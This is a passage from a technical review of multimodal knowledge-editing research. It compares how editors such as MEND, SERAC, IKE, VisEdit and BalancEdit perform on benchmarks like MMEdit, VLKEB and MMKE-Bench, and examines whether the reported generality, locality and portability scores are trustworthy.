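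For every editor in the table, scores drop most when the model generates its own stopping point. Free generation with a fixed length lowers ROME's score by only 8 points. Yang and colleagues nevertheless count teacher forcing among the main causes of inflated scores, partly because it also fixes output length.

In one example, an edited model gives the correct name and then repeats it over and over. In another, the model correctly answers "April 1st" but then makes a false statement about April 2nd. The first edit arguably changed the fact, even though the output is unusable. The scores in the last row therefore better indicate whether people could use the edited model than whether its stored fact changed.

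These results don't transfer directly to image-based edits. Many E-VQA answers are only a word or two long, so teacher forcing has few later tokens to help with. But a model can keep writing after a short answer as easily as after a long one, so the stopping rule could matter just as much. Rescoring existing multimodal edits with free generation would settle this.

Papers still differ in how they score an edited model's answers. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure because teacher forcing overestimates what a model can produce. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) checks only whether the first token of the new answer is the model's top choice. This check is usually enough for an answer like "Paris", but it would accept "Eastern Europe" in place of "Eastern Time Zone".

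### Which editors the benchmarks include

The early multimodal benchmarks mostly compare the same five editors:

- **Fine-tuning** continues ordinary training on the new answer, usually in one layer of the language model or in part of the vision module.
- **KE** (Knowledge Editor) trains a second network to predict a weight change from the edit and its gradient.
- **MEND** trains small networks that convert the gradient from fine-tuning into a more targeted weight change.
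- **SERAC** stores edits in a memory, and a classifier sends any question that seems related to a stored edit to a separate model.
- **IKE** (in-context knowledge editing) leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact into the prompt, along with examples of similar edits.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | KE | MEND | SERAC | IKE | Others | ROME, MEMIT or MultEdit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
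| MMEdit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| VLKEB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| ComprehendEdit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | HICE | No |
| OKEDIT | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | GRACE, BalancEdit | No |

Ma and colleagues propose HICE, which adds a filter to in-context editing so that unrelated questions go to the model unchanged. GRACE and BalancEdit store each edit beside one layer and apply it only when the model's internal state for a new input is close enough to the stored one. BalancEdit sets this distance threshold separately for each edit, using a reworded question as an example of an input the edit should affect and a black image as an example of one it shouldn't.

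Newer comparisons haven't filled the gap. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses both parts of MMEdit and VLKEB to compare its own method with fine-tuning, MEND, SERAC, Transformer-Patcher (which adds neurons to MLP layers) and LiveEdit (which adjusts internal states with added modules), but not with ROME, MEMIT or MultEdit.

One likely reason is that ROME and MEMIT need the subject's name in the question. MultEdit doesn't, but someone would first have to mark the visual constraint in every question.

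These results also can't show how well an edit to LLaVA's layer 2 would work on a second photograph of the same landmark. In the language model, Huang and colleagues apply fine-tuning, KE and MEND only to the last one to three layers, and Guo and colleagues use the last layer for every editor in their main comparison. SERAC and IKE supply the stored edit as text when someone asks a question, so their scores reflect how well a model uses that text.

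## How edits hold up on reworded questions and new images

An edit that works on the photograph and question used to make it usually also works on a reworded question and on another picture. On MMEdit, VLKEB and MMKE-Bench, text and image generality are mostly within a few points of reliability and of each other. But most editors also change answers about other entities, and the edits help little with questions that depend on the new fact.

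### Text and image generality on MMEdit

Cheng and colleagues concluded that image generality tends to be less robust than text generality. Their main results for MMEdit include only text generality, so the conclusion rests on one comparison of editors. That comparison tested MiniGPT-4 on E-VQA, the question-answering part of the benchmark, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the target exactly.

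Chen and colleagues report both measures for more combinations of model and editor. These are their E-VQA results, in percent:

| Editor | BLIP2-OPT: reworded question | BLIP2-OPT: new image | BLIP2-OPT: image locality | LLaVA-1.5: reworded question | LLaVA-1.5: new image | LLaVA-1.5: image locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, vision module | 16.0 | 20.2 | 88.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 91.2 |
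| Fine-tuning, last layer | 16.4 | 20.6 | 89.6 | 30.0 | 26.9 | 92.0 |
| KE | 63.0 | 66.2 | 45.9 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 73.1 |
| IKE | 91.6 | 92.3 | 1.9 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 51.1 |
| SERAC | 91.4 | 89.8 | 0.3 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 57.5 |
| MEND | 90.8 | 91.9 | 65.2 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 81.1 |
| Transformer-Patcher | 60.9 | 56.4 | 85.3 | 36.3 | 31.3 | 91.4 |
| LTE | 97.2 | 96.4 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 81.7 |
| VisEdit | 98.6 | 97.9 | 92.3 | 95.8 | 94.7 | 94.1 |

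LTE fine-tunes the whole language model to follow editing instructions placed in the prompt.

On E-VQA, text generality is higher than image generality for every editor except IKE in LLaVA-1.5. In BLIP2-OPT, image generality is higher for five of the nine editors, including KE and IKE. On captions, the other part of MMEdit, text generality is higher in 16 of 18 cases. The overall count is 28 of 36, which supports Cheng and colleagues on the direction of the difference. But the difference on E-VQA is never much more than 5 points, and often within the variation of up to 2.4 points that Chen and colleagues report for an editor's average score.

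The exceptions in BLIP2-OPT are also doubtful. Chen and colleagues took some figures for this model from Cheng and colleagues, and the IKE row seems to mix two ways of scoring. Its text score of 91.6 equals the exact-match score in the original table, where the share of correct tokens is 93.9 percent. If the image score of 92.3 counts tokens, text generality was higher, at 93.9. The KE row can't be checked this way because its text score of 63.0 matches neither of the original scores (84.2 and 92.2 percent). That score may come from an earlier version of the paper. The LLaVA results don't have this problem, since Cheng and colleagues didn't test LLaVA.

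### Why the same editor gets different scores

Whether an edit seems to generalize can depend on how it is scored. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the vision module of MiniGPT-4, the model got 72.5 percent of the answer tokens right on the edited questions and 60.0 percent on reworded ones. By exact match, the same edits scored 36.3 and 0.3 percent. The token scores suggest that rewording causes a moderate loss, while the exact-match scores suggest an almost complete failure. Their conclusion about image generality used exact match, so it may rest on differences that would look small in token scores.

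Studies also seem to apply the same editor at different strengths. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of BLIP2-OPT's language model and got 58.0 percent of the tokens right on the edited questions (reliability), but preserved only 3.1 percent of the answers to unrelated image questions (image locality). Chen and colleagues describe the same kind of fine-tuning on the same benchmark and report 24.9 percent reliability and 89.6 percent image locality. Most likely they changed the weights much less, which would preserve more unrelated answers but make the edits less reliable.

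An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this reading. They removed the cross-attention from VisEdit in LLaVA, leaving it essentially unable to edit. It still scored 33.8 percent on the edited questions, 32.0 on reworded questions and 28.9 on new images, and it preserved 99.0 percent of unrelated image answers. These are probably LLaVA's scores on E-VQA without any effective edit. Both kinds of fine-tuning scored slightly lower on the first three measures, so their locality is high only because they changed very little.

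### Real photographs in VLKEB

On VLKEB, the new picture is a real photograph of the edited entity, and the image locality questions concern lookalike entities. Huang and colleagues ran six editors on five models. Their results for LLaVA-1.5, in percent, were:

| Editor | Reliability | Reworded question | New photograph | Image locality | Portability | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
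| Fine-tuning, language model | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 55 |
| Fine-tuning, vision module | 99.8 | 99.1 | 97.6 | 18.8 | 54.4 | 41 |
| KE | 99.1 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 15.3 | 48.6 | 35 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 14.3 | 63.3 | 33 |
| SERAC | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 1.9 | 45.0 | 6 |
| MEND | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 96 |

The last column, calculated from the reported figures, combines text generality, image generality and image locality in the way that Guo and colleagues propose.

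The editors have nearly the same generality scores. Huang and colleagues attribute the high scores to how well language models handle rephrased questions and vision encoders handle similar images. Across all five models, image generality was higher than text generality in 20 of 30 cases, the opposite of the usual order on MMEdit. The kind of image may partly explain this, since a generated image may not show the edited entity.

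The largest exceptions came from fine-tuning the vision module. In Qwen-VL, these edits succeeded on 95.3 percent of reworded questions but only 62.3 percent of new photographs. In mPLUG-Owl2, the rates were 96.4 and 82.4 percent. Such an edit changes how the model processes pictures, so it can easily fit details of one photograph that another lacks. But that doesn't explain the results for MiniGPT-4, where the edits succeeded on 84.9 percent of reworded questions and 99.2 percent of new photographs.

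The vision module is harder to edit than the language model in some experiments, but not in all. Cheng and colleagues found that MEND's reliability in BLIP-2 was 99.4 percent when it edited the language model but 65.2 percent when it edited the vision module. They suggest this is because editing the last language layer affects the output directly, whereas editing the vision module affects only the language model's input. But on VLKEB, every model gave the new answer to at least 97 percent of the edited questions after its vision module was fine-tuned.

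### High generality without looking at the picture

SERAC and IKE scored higher on new photographs than on reworded questions in all ten of their VLKEB results, but this is weak evidence of how well they handle images. In VLKEB, SERAC's classifier is based on BERT, a text model, and the image generality test reuses the edited question word for word, so the classifier can find the stored edit whatever the photograph shows. IKE's prompt includes the new fact regardless of the picture.

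The same shortcut fails when a similar question is about another entity. SERAC preserved only 0.8 to 4.5 percent of the answers in VLKEB's image locality test, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues explain that the questions resemble the edit, so the classifier sends them to SERAC's separate model. Any change in the answer counts against locality, so the scores don't show how often the model gave the edited answer for the wrong entity.

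Guo and colleagues give an example where the edited answer itself spreads. They changed the answer to "What brand is this computer?" from HP to Lenovo for a picture of an HP computer, then repeated the question with other pictures:

| Editor | Another HP computer | A Dell computer | A black image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | HP | Dell | black |
| IKE | Lenovo | Lenovo | Lenovo |
| MEND | Lenovo | Lenovo | Lenovo |
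| GRACE | HP | Dell | black |
| BalancEdit | Lenovo | Dell | black |

IKE and MEND pass an image generality test here because they give the new answer for the other HP computer. But they also give it for the black image, which means the words of the question were enough to trigger the edit. GRACE has the opposite problem, as its edit doesn't carry over to a second picture of an HP computer. Guo and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate their method, and MEND does worse in it than in the VLKEB results.

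On VLKEB, MEND is the only editor that consistently combines high generality with good image locality, which ranged from 78.7 to 92.7 percent across the five models. Only two of the other editors' 25 image locality scores were above 50 percent, and neither exceeded 53. Huang and colleagues attribute MEND's results to its training, which penalizes changes to unrelated answers, and to the more detailed signals it uses to calculate weight changes. If one of the other editors changed a model's answer for the Space Needle's location to Paris, getting "Paris" for a second photograph of the tower would be weak evidence that the edit was specific, since the answer for the CN Tower would often change too.

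### Applying the new answer in VLKEB

High generality did not lead to high portability either. Huang and colleagues found that in four of the five models, fine-tuning the language model gave a portability score below 36.8 percent, the average for the unedited models. IKE usually scored highest (63.3 percent in LLaVA-1.5), probably because it states the new fact in the prompt, where the model can reason from it. Scores fell further as the questions required longer chains of facts.

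Huang and colleagues then made a second edit that taught the model the fact needed for the portability question. For example, after an edit that makes the model identify Messi as Ronaldo, the second edit might teach it where Ronaldo plays. In LLaVA-1.5, portability rose to between 71 and 85 percent for the four editors tested.

They found that SERAC, at least, improved because its memory often returned only the second edit, which contains the answer. The model didn't need to combine the two facts or know whom the photograph now represented. Fine-tuning and MEND might benefit from a similar shortcut, because they train the weights to produce the same answer. A control experiment could apply only the second edit and leave Messi's identity unchanged. If the score rose just as much, the first edit would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

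### MMKE-Bench

*MMKE-Bench* (2025) is meant to be harder than these benchmarks. It represents each edit as a picture with a paragraph of description instead of a single short answer. The dataset contains 2,940 pieces of knowledge and 8,363 images, and its edits are of three kinds:

- **Visual entity edits** change facts about a person, building, animal or other entity. One example replaces Zlatan Ibrahimović's picture with one of the footballer Wayne Rooney and changes details such as nationality and club.
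- **Visual semantic edits** change the meaning of something visible, such as where play restarts after a referee signals offside.
- **User-specific edits** add personal information, such as a user's connection to a particular toy or university.

Text reliability is tested with questions that a model can answer without a picture, and image reliability with questions that refer to the entity by phrases such as "the person in the image". Each question asks about one detail from the description, so even the reliability tests require the model to use the edited text in a new form. The image generality test keeps the question but replaces the picture with a random one of the same entity. The random choice should make this test harder than VLKEB's, which starts from pairs of similar photographs. Text generality is not tested.

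The study used BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 and scored answers by the share of correct tokens. These are the results for visual entity edits in LLaVA-1.5, in percent:

| Editor | Text reliability | Image reliability | New image | Image locality | Portability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 53.9 | 49.5 | 49.3 | 17.6 | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuning, alignment module | 35.7 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 9.2 | 37.6 |
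| IKE | 63.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 17.4 | 51.3 |
| SERAC | 35.7 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 99.3 | 40.2 |
| MEND | 51.3 | 47.2 | 46.6 | 75.3 | 41.8 |
| KE | 46.5 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 18.7 | 48.8 |

The alignment module connects the vision encoder to the language model.

Image generality was within 1.1 points of image reliability for every editor on all three models. *MMKE-Bench* attributes this to the models' ability to extract the features that different pictures of an object share. That may be true, but the scores could also be similar without an effective edit. For example, a model that answers from the wording of the question alone would score about the same on both pictures.

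We can estimate an unedited LLaVA's scores from the table. Fine-tuning the alignment module cannot affect text-only questions, and text locality was 100 percent, so this editor's 35.7 percent text reliability must be the unedited model's score. SERAC's text reliability matches this editor's to within rounding in LLaVA, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, and its locality is near 100 percent. SERAC therefore seems to have left nearly all answers unchanged, which makes its row a reasonable estimate of the unedited model's performance throughout.

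Compared with that estimate, IKE improved accuracy by 25 points on both the edited picture and the new one. Fine-tuning the language model improved it by about 14 points on both, and MEND by about 12. These gains therefore carry over almost completely to new real pictures, but the edits are much weaker than on VLKEB. Image locality is also low for IKE, KE and fine-tuning, so the words of the question may be triggering the new answer.

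Portability looks worse when compared with the unedited model's score. MEND and fine-tuning the language model raised it by 1 to 2 points, and fine-tuning the alignment module lowered it by nearly 3. KE raised it by 8.5 points and IKE by 11. A typical portability question requires the edited fact, such as who designed a building, and then another fact, such as when the designer was born. An edit that changes the first answer evidently does little to correct the second, unless the editor also uses the edited text at test time, as KE and IKE do.

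*MMKE-Bench* says KE has strong portability because it changes the model's parameters. MEND and fine-tuning also change parameters, but their results don't support such a general explanation.

For the other two kinds of edit, the portability questions use a combined picture. A model might see two referees and be asked the shirt color of the one signaling offside. Portability in LLaVA ranged from 14.5 to 27.8 percent for visual semantic edits and from 13.1 to 23.7 percent for user-specific ones. These questions also test whether the model can tell two things in one picture apart, so they aren't comparable with questions about a designer's birth year.

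The clearest case of image generality falling well below reliability is also among the visual semantic edits. After its alignment module was fine-tuned, LLaVA scored 51.4 percent on the edited picture and 40.7 percent on a new one. As with Qwen-VL on VLKEB, the edit changed the part of the model that handles images. In the user-specific edits, however, the score was higher on new pictures (43.7 percent) than on the edited ones (40.2 percent).

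SERAC's image locality is 99.3 percent on *MMKE-Bench*, which takes its locality questions from VLKEB, but only 1.9 percent on VLKEB itself. The difference probably comes from the edits. In VLKEB, the edits and locality questions both concern which entity a picture shows, so the classifier fails to tell them apart. In *MMKE-Bench*, the edits concern facts in a description, and the classifier apparently finds no match. The same editor's locality score can therefore vary widely depending on how closely the test questions resemble the edit.

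### After a series of edits

All the results so far come from testing each edit alone on a fresh copy of the model. MEND has the best balance of generality and locality for a single edit, but it stopped working when edits were made one after another. It produced invalid numbers after about 14 edits in MiniGPT-4, 20 in LLaVA and 50 in BLIP2-OPT. Huang and colleagues, who ran this test, attribute the failure to the editor's training on the original model, as Gu and colleagues do for LDKE.

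SERAC stores its edits in memory and doesn't lose them, but its text generality fell as the memory filled up because a reworded question can match the wrong stored edit. Its image generality stayed the same because that test repeats the stored question exactly. This is another sign that the image test measures text matching for SERAC.

Models edited by fine-tuning gradually lost earlier edits. On visual entities in *MMKE-Bench*, LLaVA's image generality fell from 48.5 to 44.5 percent over ten successive edits to the language model, and from 39.4 to 31.4 percent when the edits changed the alignment module. With SERAC it stayed at 33.9 percent, which is close to the estimate for an unedited model. SERAC's edits therefore had little effect on this score to begin with, so its stability is weak evidence for the paper's claim that SERAC preserves edited knowledge.

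### Editors that prepare for variation

Some editors train on variations of the input or use them to decide where an edit applies. VisEdit is an example of the first approach. Chen and colleagues trained its adapter with a loss that covers the edited pair, unrelated inputs and two variations:

$$\ell_{\text{gen}} = -\log P_{\theta'}(y_e \mid i_r, x_e) - \log P_{\theta'}(y_e \mid i_e, x_r)$$

The first term penalizes the edited model for giving the new answer a low probability when the picture changes, and the second does the same when the wording changes. The adapter therefore trains on the same kinds of variation that the benchmark tests.

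In LLaVA-1.5, VisEdit reached 94.7 percent on new images in E-VQA, 2.6 points above MEND, while its image locality was 13 points higher. In BLIP2-OPT, it led MEND by 6 points on new images and 27 on image locality. VisEdit's main advantage is therefore in preserving other answers, which DualEdit's gate later did even better.

The adapter's depth affected reliability and generality almost equally. In BLIP2-OPT, both measures of generality were within 1 point of reliability at layer 19 and within 3 points at layer 30, where all three scores were much lower. No tested layer gave an edit that worked well on the original image but poorly on others. Layer 19 scored higher than layer 0 on both measures of generality, but by only 3.5 points on new images.

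Chen and colleagues also show that VisEdit can locate the relevant part of a picture that looks different from the one used for the edit. After an edit involving a banana, it selected the banana in a new picture even though only one of the two bananas was peeled. This is good evidence that it generalizes across a kind of object, but to handle a specific entity such as the Space Needle, the adapter would also have to distinguish it from other towers. Chen and colleagues tested VisEdit only on the two parts of MMEdit, where the new pictures come from an image generator, so the results don't show whether its gains hold for real photographs of a single entity.

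BalancEdit instead estimates how far each edit should reach. Guo and colleagues store three things for an edit: a key, which is the average internal state just before a chosen layer; a copy of that layer fine-tuned on the new answer; and a radius. The model uses the fine-tuned copy only for inputs whose state lies within the radius of the key. The radius is

$$\epsilon = (1-\alpha)\,d(\text{Pos}, k) + \alpha\,d(\text{Neg}, k)$$

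Here $k$ is the key, $d$ measures distance, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the positive example, which rewords the question, and the negative example, which uses a black image. If the positive and negative examples are at distances 2 and 10 from the key and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the radius is 4. Guo and colleagues need no other training data for an edit.

The two examples don't measure the variation that matters most for visual entities. The positive example keeps the same photograph, so it doesn't show how far another view of the Space Needle might be from the key. The negative example is a black image, which is probably much farther from the key than a photograph of another tower. Suppose a night view of the Space Needle lies at distance 5 and a daytime view of the CN Tower at distance 3. With a radius of 4, the edit would miss the first and affect the second. A better estimate would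 use a second photograph of the edited entity as the positive example and a lookalike as the negative one.

Guo and colleagues report that BalancEdit outperforms the other editors they tested, and the computer example shows the intended behavior. But both of their benchmarks, MMEdit and OKEDIT, use generated pictures, so, as with VisEdit, the tests can't establish that the method recognizes a particular entity in different real photographs.

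### Editors with a closed-form update

These results mostly cover fine-tuning, trained editors and methods that add memory or modules. MMKE-Bench and the other benchmarks don't include ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MultEdit, so their scores can't be used to judge locate-then-edit methods.

*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* does apply editors of this kind to multimodal models. It tests MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET (another method that edits weights directly) in Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2, which can generate images as well as text. The study makes a series of factual edits and checks whether they carry over to generated images. For the Space Needle, the equivalent test would be whether a model edited to place the tower in Paris also draws it there. MMEdit and VLKEB test the opposite direction, where the model receives an image and answers in text.

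The researchers found that AlphaEdit's standard projection can restrict an edit too much and make generation worse, so they used a softer version for models in which text and images share a backbone. An editor that protects text well may therefore need different settings in a multimodal model.

The closest evidence for questions about pictures is MultEdit's own test, which kept the photograph the same. VLKEB already has the second photographs and lookalike entities needed to extend that test.

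## Whether an edit changes the recognition or the fact

After an edit with one photograph of the Space Needle, a model answers "Paris" when asked which city the building is in. It may now mistake the tower for another one, such as the Eiffel Tower, and give that tower's city. It may still recognize the Space Needle but place it in Paris. Or it may have learned to respond to this picture and question, or to some part of them, with "Paris", without connecting the answer to any tower. Further questions can tell these apart:

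| What the edit changed | New photograph of the Space Needle, same question | "Which city is the Space Needle in?", no picture | Edited photograph, "When did this building open?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition (the tower is now the Eiffel Tower) | "Paris", if the change carries over to other views | "Seattle" | "1889" |
| The fact about the Space Needle | "Paris" | "Paris" | "1962" |
| A direct link from the input to "Paris" | "Paris" or "Seattle", depending on what triggers the link | Probably "Seattle" | "1962" |

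Testing with the new photograph, the usual test of image generality, is the worst way to distinguish them. Asking for the country doesn't distinguish the first two either, because both lead to "France".

Whether an edit should change the recognition or the fact depends on the original mistake. *MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that mistakes a picture of the footballer Lionel Messi for one of Alexis Mac Allister, and therefore answers that the man plays for Liverpool. An edit could correct this answer by changing Mac Allister's club in the model to Inter Miami, Messi's club, but the model would still misidentify Messi and would now give the wrong club for Mac Allister.

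### Editing each link separately

Zhang and colleagues split what a model knows about a picture into two links:

$$(i, e) \times_{e=s} (s, r, o) = (i, r, o)$$

The first link connects an image $i$ to an entity $e$. The second is a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and object $o$. When the entity is the subject of the fact, the two combine into a link from the image to the object. MC-MKE edits each of the three and then asks a consistency question, which the model should answer differently if the edit reached the other links. These examples use the cover of H. G. Wells's *The Invisible Man*:

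| Link edited | Input for the edit | New answer | Consistency question | Expected answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image to entity | Cover, which book it is | *The Pilgrim's Progress* | Cover, language of the book | English |
| Fact | Title only, language of the book | Sanskrit | Cover, language of the book | Sanskrit |
| Image to object | Cover, language of the book | Sanskrit | Title only, language of the book | Sanskrit |

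The last kind of edit is ambiguous because a model could also satisfy it by mistaking the cover for that of a Sanskrit book. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a sentence to the prompt stating that the book's language has changed.

The first example is flawed because Wells also wrote in English, so a model that ignores the edit still passes the consistency question. Such cases may not be rare. After MEND edited the vision part of MiniGPT-v2, the model gave the new identity for only 7.6 percent of the edited pictures but answered 11.4 percent of the consistency questions correctly. At least some of those correct answers must have come from something other than a successful edit.

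Zhang and colleagues took their facts from MQuAKE, a dataset for editing text models, and downloaded pictures of the subjects from Google. They kept a fact only if the models could recall it from the subject's name, recognize the subject in the picture, and answer the question from the picture. These filters exclude facts affected by the recall gap, so a model doesn't fail the consistency test because of a weakness it had before the edit.

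The test set contains 2,884 edits: 920 to the image-entity link, 982 to the fact and 982 to the combined link. The combined edits reuse material from the fact edits, so there are fewer than 2,884 separate facts. For the image generality test, Zhang and colleagues used the five downloaded pictures that best matched each entity according to CLIP scores. As in VLKEB, selecting pictures with CLIP probably favors typical views. Some of the pictures, such as the Wells cover and an ESPN logo, also contain the name in writing, so the model may only have to read it.

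Zhang and colleagues tested InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, both with 7-billion-parameter backbones. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the target or one of its listed aliases. The table gives their fine-tuning results in percent. "Vision" means the alignment module between the vision encoder and the language model, and "language" means only the last layer of the language model.

| Link edited | Model | Part edited | Edited question | Reworded question | New image | Unrelated questions | Consistency |
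| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image to entity | InstructBLIP | Vision | 89.6 | 24.1 | 90.3 | 0.3 | 38.1 |
| Image to entity | InstructBLIP | Language | 98.5 | 78.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Image to entity | MiniGPT-v2 | Vision | 98.0 | 98.1 | 91.5 | 66.4 | 16.7 |
| Image to entity | MiniGPT-v2 | Language | 95.8 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 0.6 | 8.7 |
| Fact | InstructBLIP | Vision | 91.8 | 17.8 | – | 4.2 | 87.6 |
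| Fact | InstructBLIP | Language | 99.5 | 79.6 | – | 4.0 | 90.4 |
| Fact | MiniGPT-v2 | Vision | 98.8 | 97.7 | – | 24.8 | 31.7 |
| Fact | MiniGPT-v2 | Language | 97.4 | 93.7 | – | 2.0 | 91.2 |
| Image to object | InstructBLIP | Vision | 84.8 | 34.3 | 85.1 | 2.8 | 76.4 |
| Image to object | InstructBLIP | Language | 91.7 | 81.9 | 91.5 | 4.9 | 86.5 |
| Image to object | MiniGPT-v2 | Vision | 99.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 73.7 | 24.1 |
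| Image to object | MiniGPT-v2 | Language | 88.5 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 2.0 | 84.3 |

The high consistency scores for the last two kinds of edit are weaker evidence than they seem, because the expected answer is the same word as in the edit, and a model that answers "Sanskrit" to everything would pass. Fine-tuning the language part probably had roughly this effect, since the edited models kept at most 5 percent of their answers to unrelated questions.

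Edits to the image-entity link are a better test because the correct answer to the consistency question differs from the answer used in the edit. Fine-tuning the language part scored only about 9 percent on consistency. Fine-tuning the vision part scored higher, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be the better choice for changing what a model recognizes. But its best result, 38.1 percent in InstructBLIP, came from an edit that changed almost every unrelated answer. In MiniGPT-v2, where the edit preserved two thirds of the unrelated answers, consistency was 16.7 percent, not far above what the model may score without a successful edit.

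The image-to-object edit of MiniGPT-v2's vision part shows that the ordinary measures can mislead. The edit worked on 99.0 percent of edited questions, 98.8 percent of reworded ones and 93.3 percent of new images, and it preserved most unrelated answers. But the model gave the new answer to only 24.1 percent of the questions that named the entity in text. For example, it answered "Sanskrit" when shown the cover of Wells's *The Invisible Man* and asked about the book's language, but usually didn't when the question gave the book's title instead.

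The same module also produced a direct link in the fact edits. MC-MKE pairs text-only questions with a black image because the models take an image as input. After fine-tuning with the black image, MiniGPT-v2 gave the new answer to 98.8 percent of the edited questions. When the real picture replaced the black image and the question no longer named the entity, it gave the new answer to only 31.7 percent.

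MEND provides the best evidence that changing a model's weights can alter a fact so that the model also uses the new version when it answers from a picture. After MEND edited facts in InstructBLIP's language part, the model gave the new answer to 66.5 percent of the text questions and 55.9 percent of the picture questions, and it kept 79.3 percent of its unrelated answers. In MiniGPT-v2, the same method succeeded on only 2.9 percent of edits. IKE had the highest consistency after edits to the image-entity link, with 49 percent in InstructBLIP and 61 percent in MiniGPT-v2, but it works by putting the new identity into the prompt as text, without changing the weights.

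SERAC preserved far more unrelated answers than fine-tuning, but its other scores add little information. Zhang and colleagues answered any question that SERAC matched to an edit with a copy of the model whose language part had been fine-tuned, so SERAC's consistency scores are identical to those of language fine-tuning.

### A new name for the old entity

An identity edit can also leave the model recognizing the original entity but calling it by the new name. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* with EC-Bench, which extends VLKEB. In their running example, an edit makes the model identify a photograph of Joe Biden as Donald Trump. They then ask the model for Biden's full name without showing a picture. They also show it the photograph and ask about facts that are true only of Biden, such as where he went to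 university, or only of Trump.

After an ideal edit, the model would give Trump's name for the photograph, still know Biden's name, and answer questions about the photograph with facts about Trump. The results for LLaVA-1.5, in percent, were:

| Editor | New name for the photograph | New name for the old person, text only | Old person's facts, from the photograph | New person's facts, from the photograph |
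| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning, vision module | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| MEND | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 75.4 | 92.2 | 48.1 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| KE | 99.2 | 96.1 | 92.7 | 38.1 |

The unedited model is very unlikely to have called Biden "Trump" a quarter of the time, so these scores probably give credit for individual tokens, and only changes from the first row are informative.

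MEND had the best balance of generality and locality on VLKEB, but here it changed little beyond the name. The edited model recalled facts about the old person as often as before, and facts about the new person no more often than before. It also usually gave the new name when asked about the old person in text.

Wu and colleagues conclude that editors create a false association between the two people instead of changing the link from image to person. The results also fit a simpler explanation. The text question, "What is the full name of Biden?", closely resembles the question used for the edit, so the words "full name" alone could trigger "Trump". Asking for the full name of a third politician would distinguish the two explanations.

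Fine-tuning the vision module caused no confusion in the text-only test because text-only questions don't use that module. Answers to questions asked with the photograph are better evidence of its effects. In LLaVA-1.5, the score for old facts fell by 41 points and the score for new facts rose by 14. In Qwen-VL, the edit disrupted the old identity without giving the model a usable new one. The score for old facts fell from 72.6 to 35.0 percent, while the score for new facts stayed at about 32 percent.

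Wu and colleagues also report that restricting edits to the stage where a model links the image to an entity greatly reduces the confusion. Hase and colleagues found that the location of an edit to a text model has little effect on whether the edit succeeds. Location may have more effect on which link the edit changes.

### Related and unrelated questions about one picture

An edit that changes more than one response should also change the model's answers to questions that depend on the edited answer. Zeng, Yang and colleagues built a test of this called FGVEdit in *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* (2024). They took pictures with several questions each from VQAv2, used the first question for the edit, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether changing its answer would affect the answers to the others. For example, correcting "bird" to "kite" affects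 the answer to a question about the object's string but not to one about the color of the grass.

GPT-4o-mini judged each pair of questions twice, once with the picture and once without. Zeng and colleagues preferred pairs that the model could classify only with the picture, so that an editor could not succeed by comparing the wording alone. The dataset has 11,112 samples, a quarter of them for testing. Its main measure, specificity, averages the share of related questions answered correctly and the share of unrelated answers left unchanged.

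Fine-tuning BLIP2-OPT's language model gave a specificity of 24.2 percent. SERAC scored 31.9 percent, because its text classifier treated most questions about the same picture as related to the edit. Zeng and colleagues' editor, MSCKE, replaces this classifier with one that also uses the picture. It scored 61.6 percent, and a version that calculates the new answers with MEND scored 68.4 percent. On MiniGPT-4, the two versions scored 57.2 and 72.0 percent.

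Gu and colleagues, who developed LDKE, report the two halves separately, in percent:

| Editor | BLIP2-OPT: related | BLIP2-OPT: unrelated | Gemma 3: related | Gemma 3: unrelated | InternVL3.5: related | InternVL3.5: unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 12.6 | 35.9 | 28.0 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| Fine-tuning, vision part | 8.7 | 24.4 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 4.9 |
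| IKE | 16.0 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 30.7 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| VisEdit | 53.9 | 47.8 | 51.1 | 43.3 | 64.4 | 16.3 |
| MEND | 59.0 | 71.6 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 70.9 | 19.8 |
| MSCKE | 53.7 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 16.3 | 69.0 | 12.1 |
| LDKE | 61.1 | 86.2 | 53.2 | 65.2 | 73.3 | 23.5 |

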